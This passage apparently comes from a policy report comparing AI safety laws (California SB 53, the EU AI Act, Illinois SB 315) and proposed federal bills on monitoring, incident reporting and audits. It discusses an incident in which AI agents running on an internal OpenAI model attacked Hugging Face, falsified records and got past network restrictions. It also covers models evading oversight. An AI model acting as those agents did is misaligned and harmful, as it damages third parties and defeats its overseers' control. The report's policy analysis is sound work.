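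California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

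The law does not specify whether the reinforcement learning total includes the computation a model uses to generate its attempts, though the wording seems broad enough to cover it. Including it could determine whether the law applies. Suppose pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the weight updates in reinforcement learning take another 1 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the model generates ten tokens for each one it is trained on, as in the earlier example, generation adds about 3.3 × 10^25 and raises the total to 1.13 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

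### Promises that become binding

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it contains no general duty to monitor. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

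The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that lawmakers included internal use because a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it.

A company is legally required to monitor only as much as its framework promises, which gives it a reason to promise little. If its framework committed it to reading 99.9% of its agents' sessions, it would break the law by reading only 99% in a month. The company could hardly violate a framework that mentions "automated monitoring" without giving a number.

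OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the European rules, is closer to the second kind. Its passages on safeguards and incidents list classifiers, automated detection, human review and reports from staff and users, but give no figures for coverage or catch rates. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal models, although most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model.

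Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers' reports must summarize their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly exaggerated its monitoring could therefore break the law even if its framework promised nothing specific.

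### Which incidents a company must report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
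- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The definition is narrow enough that the Hugging Face attack may not qualify. Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The attack comes closest to the deception category, since the agents falsified records and got past network restrictions. But METR found little sign that they meant to deceive people, and OpenAI could dispute that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, though that exclusion might not apply because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. The first category covers the theft of a model's weights only if somebody is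 hurt.

The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so even if the incident had qualified, a report in August could have been on time. A company with better monitoring will discover and have to report more incidents, which gives companies an incentive to monitor less. The US law on child sexual abuse material creates the same incentive.

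Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries give the state some information about work that outsiders otherwise see little of. But they rely on the company's own assessments, and events can move much faster than the reporting schedule. Only 16 days passed between the alert of 27 June at OpenAI and the day Hugging Face shut the agents out.

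### What the state can verify

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examined how to put this into practice. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The purpose is to collect evidence now so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

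So far, oversight relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Singer and colleagues treat several basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a company, read its logs or test its monitors. Soon after the law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that it offers no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial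 Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law creates no dedicated regulator and does not require a means of shutting models down or audits of their chains of thought.

Whistleblowers may therefore be the state's best source of information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that nobody was monitoring a set of tests might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

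An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final version dropped this requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to a later California Assembly analysis, the final changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

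California passed two more laws on auditors in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which companies can choose to use (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A court can consider such an audit if someone later sues the company. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards.

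### The European Union and Illinois

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can learn of a run before it ends. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

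A Code of Practice sets out the EU AI Act's requirements in more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Unlike SB 53, it calls for developers to keep monitoring a model's risks after release, for example through user feedback and access for outside researchers. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, with the shortest for severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the Hugging Face attack would fit the European definition of a reportable incident more easily than the Californian one. However, the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and it is less clear whether it applies to a model that never leaves the company. New York's law sets a single 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

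Unlike California, the Commission can also demand documents, have experts test a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law's safety provisions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as one of three state laws enacted by October 2026, along with California's and New York's.

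| Law | Duty to monitor | Duty to report | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whatever the company promises in its framework | Framework, release reports, critical incidents, summaries of internal risk | None required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Continued monitoring after release | Notice of large models, risk reports, serious incidents | Outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can investigate |
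| Illinois SB 315 | No separate duty in the provisions quoted here | Framework and incidents | Yearly independent audit |

An Illinois auditor can find out whether a company kept the promises in its framework, while California requires nobody to check. But a company that never promised to monitor cybersecurity tests could pass the audit without monitoring any. A yearly audit is also slow for companies that release several models a year.

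### California's lawsuit and its next steps

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

A lawsuit could reveal more about OpenAI's monitoring than SB 53 does, because a court can order the company to produce alerts, messages and logs. It could also encourage other developers to monitor the kinds of work that OpenAI did not. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, may take years, and could make companies more careful about what they write down or share with assessors.

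Two days later the state proposed much stronger rules. Under the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set safety standards itself and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It would also widen incident reporting, and could order an emergency shutdown or cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

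None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As Moses notes, Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of lawmakers agree to an earlier date, so a bill passed in 2027 without that support would apply from 2028.

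### What Congress is considering

Federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the agreement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

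Lawmakers first focused on replacing state rules with national ones. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports and impose duties that increase with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that this bill also aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

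Pressure for stronger rules grew over the summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups also urged Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

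*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws.

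Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed his own legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

| Proposal | What the government could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
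| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Tests by its own evaluators inside companies, before internal or external use | Models that fail its standards, and capability growth above a set rate |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside tests and the work of evaluators inside companies | Risky training, and the early use of a much stronger model to build its successor |

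The SAFE draft would reveal the most about how companies monitor their own agents, because government evaluators would work inside the company and test models before employees could use them. MONITOR's licence applies before release, so such a licence would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

SAFE would also let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated research. To enforce it, evaluators would need to measure how much of the research AI agents do on their own. A company could satisfy a crude measure by having people approve work they had barely read.

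Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would face few of its duties before July 2028, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. The draft's limited Republican support may be a bigger problem than the delay. It has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### What compliance costs

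Official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not the companies'. California's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). This estimate seems out of date because it is based on the department reviewing the incident reports, which the final law assigned to the Office of Emergency Services.

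Supporters of SB 53 argued that it required large companies to do little beyond what they already did voluntarily. If a developer employed ten people, at $300,000 a year each, to write and maintain the required documents, it would spend $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest developer the bill classes as "large" and 0.01% for one with revenue of $30 billion. Monitoring can cost far more, as OpenAI's 20% overhead shows, but SB 53 doesn't require any particular amount of monitoring.

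On these assumptions, a single maximum penalty would be a third of the cost of a year's compliance. A company that ignored several duties could face several penalties, and it probably fears bad publicity more than fines. Still, the fine alone is a weak reason to comply. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold face no fine, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

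Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed SB 53. Few small firms can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the bill mostly avoids the usual worry that start-ups cannot afford the lawyers and paperwork that large companies can. But its revenue test could let a new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers train a frontier model without having to publish a framework or report on its internal use.

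### Who benefits from the rules

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that leading companies want rules they can easily meet and their rivals cannot. Mandatory testing and long delays could protect companies that are already ahead.

A company can also capture regulation by making it weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Amodei's November plan is hard to dismiss as weak because it would let the government block training. The best protection against either kind of capture is for someone other than the companies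 to set the standards and check that they are met, as California's recommendations and the SAFE draft propose.

That requires officials with technical expertise, which few people have. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the report behind SB 53 and contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor to the Carnegie report has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean regulators and companies recruit from the same small group.

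Companies reasonably fear that reports will expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 lets them redact published documents if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn whether a particular company reported a particular incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous.

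Defenders of SB 53 consider its narrow requirements a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, and AEI argues that detailed rules would fall behind a fast-changing technology. Their argument partly holds for monitoring. If a 2024 law had required companies to read every chain of thought, it might have locked in a method that is now losing its value. But a law can require a company to publish what share of each kind of work it monitors, and let an auditor check the figure, without prescribing how the monitor works.

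### Thresholds that go out of date

More efficient algorithms weaken legal thresholds too. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train would take 2 × 10^25, and California's law would no longer cover it. The EU's lower threshold would still cover it, but it also covers many models now well behind the frontier.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law.

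Computation meets those two tests better than some newer measures do. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, but before training a model a company can only forecast its perplexity, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the model. A law could use computation to determine who must report a planned run and evaluations of the finished model to determine which further duties apply.
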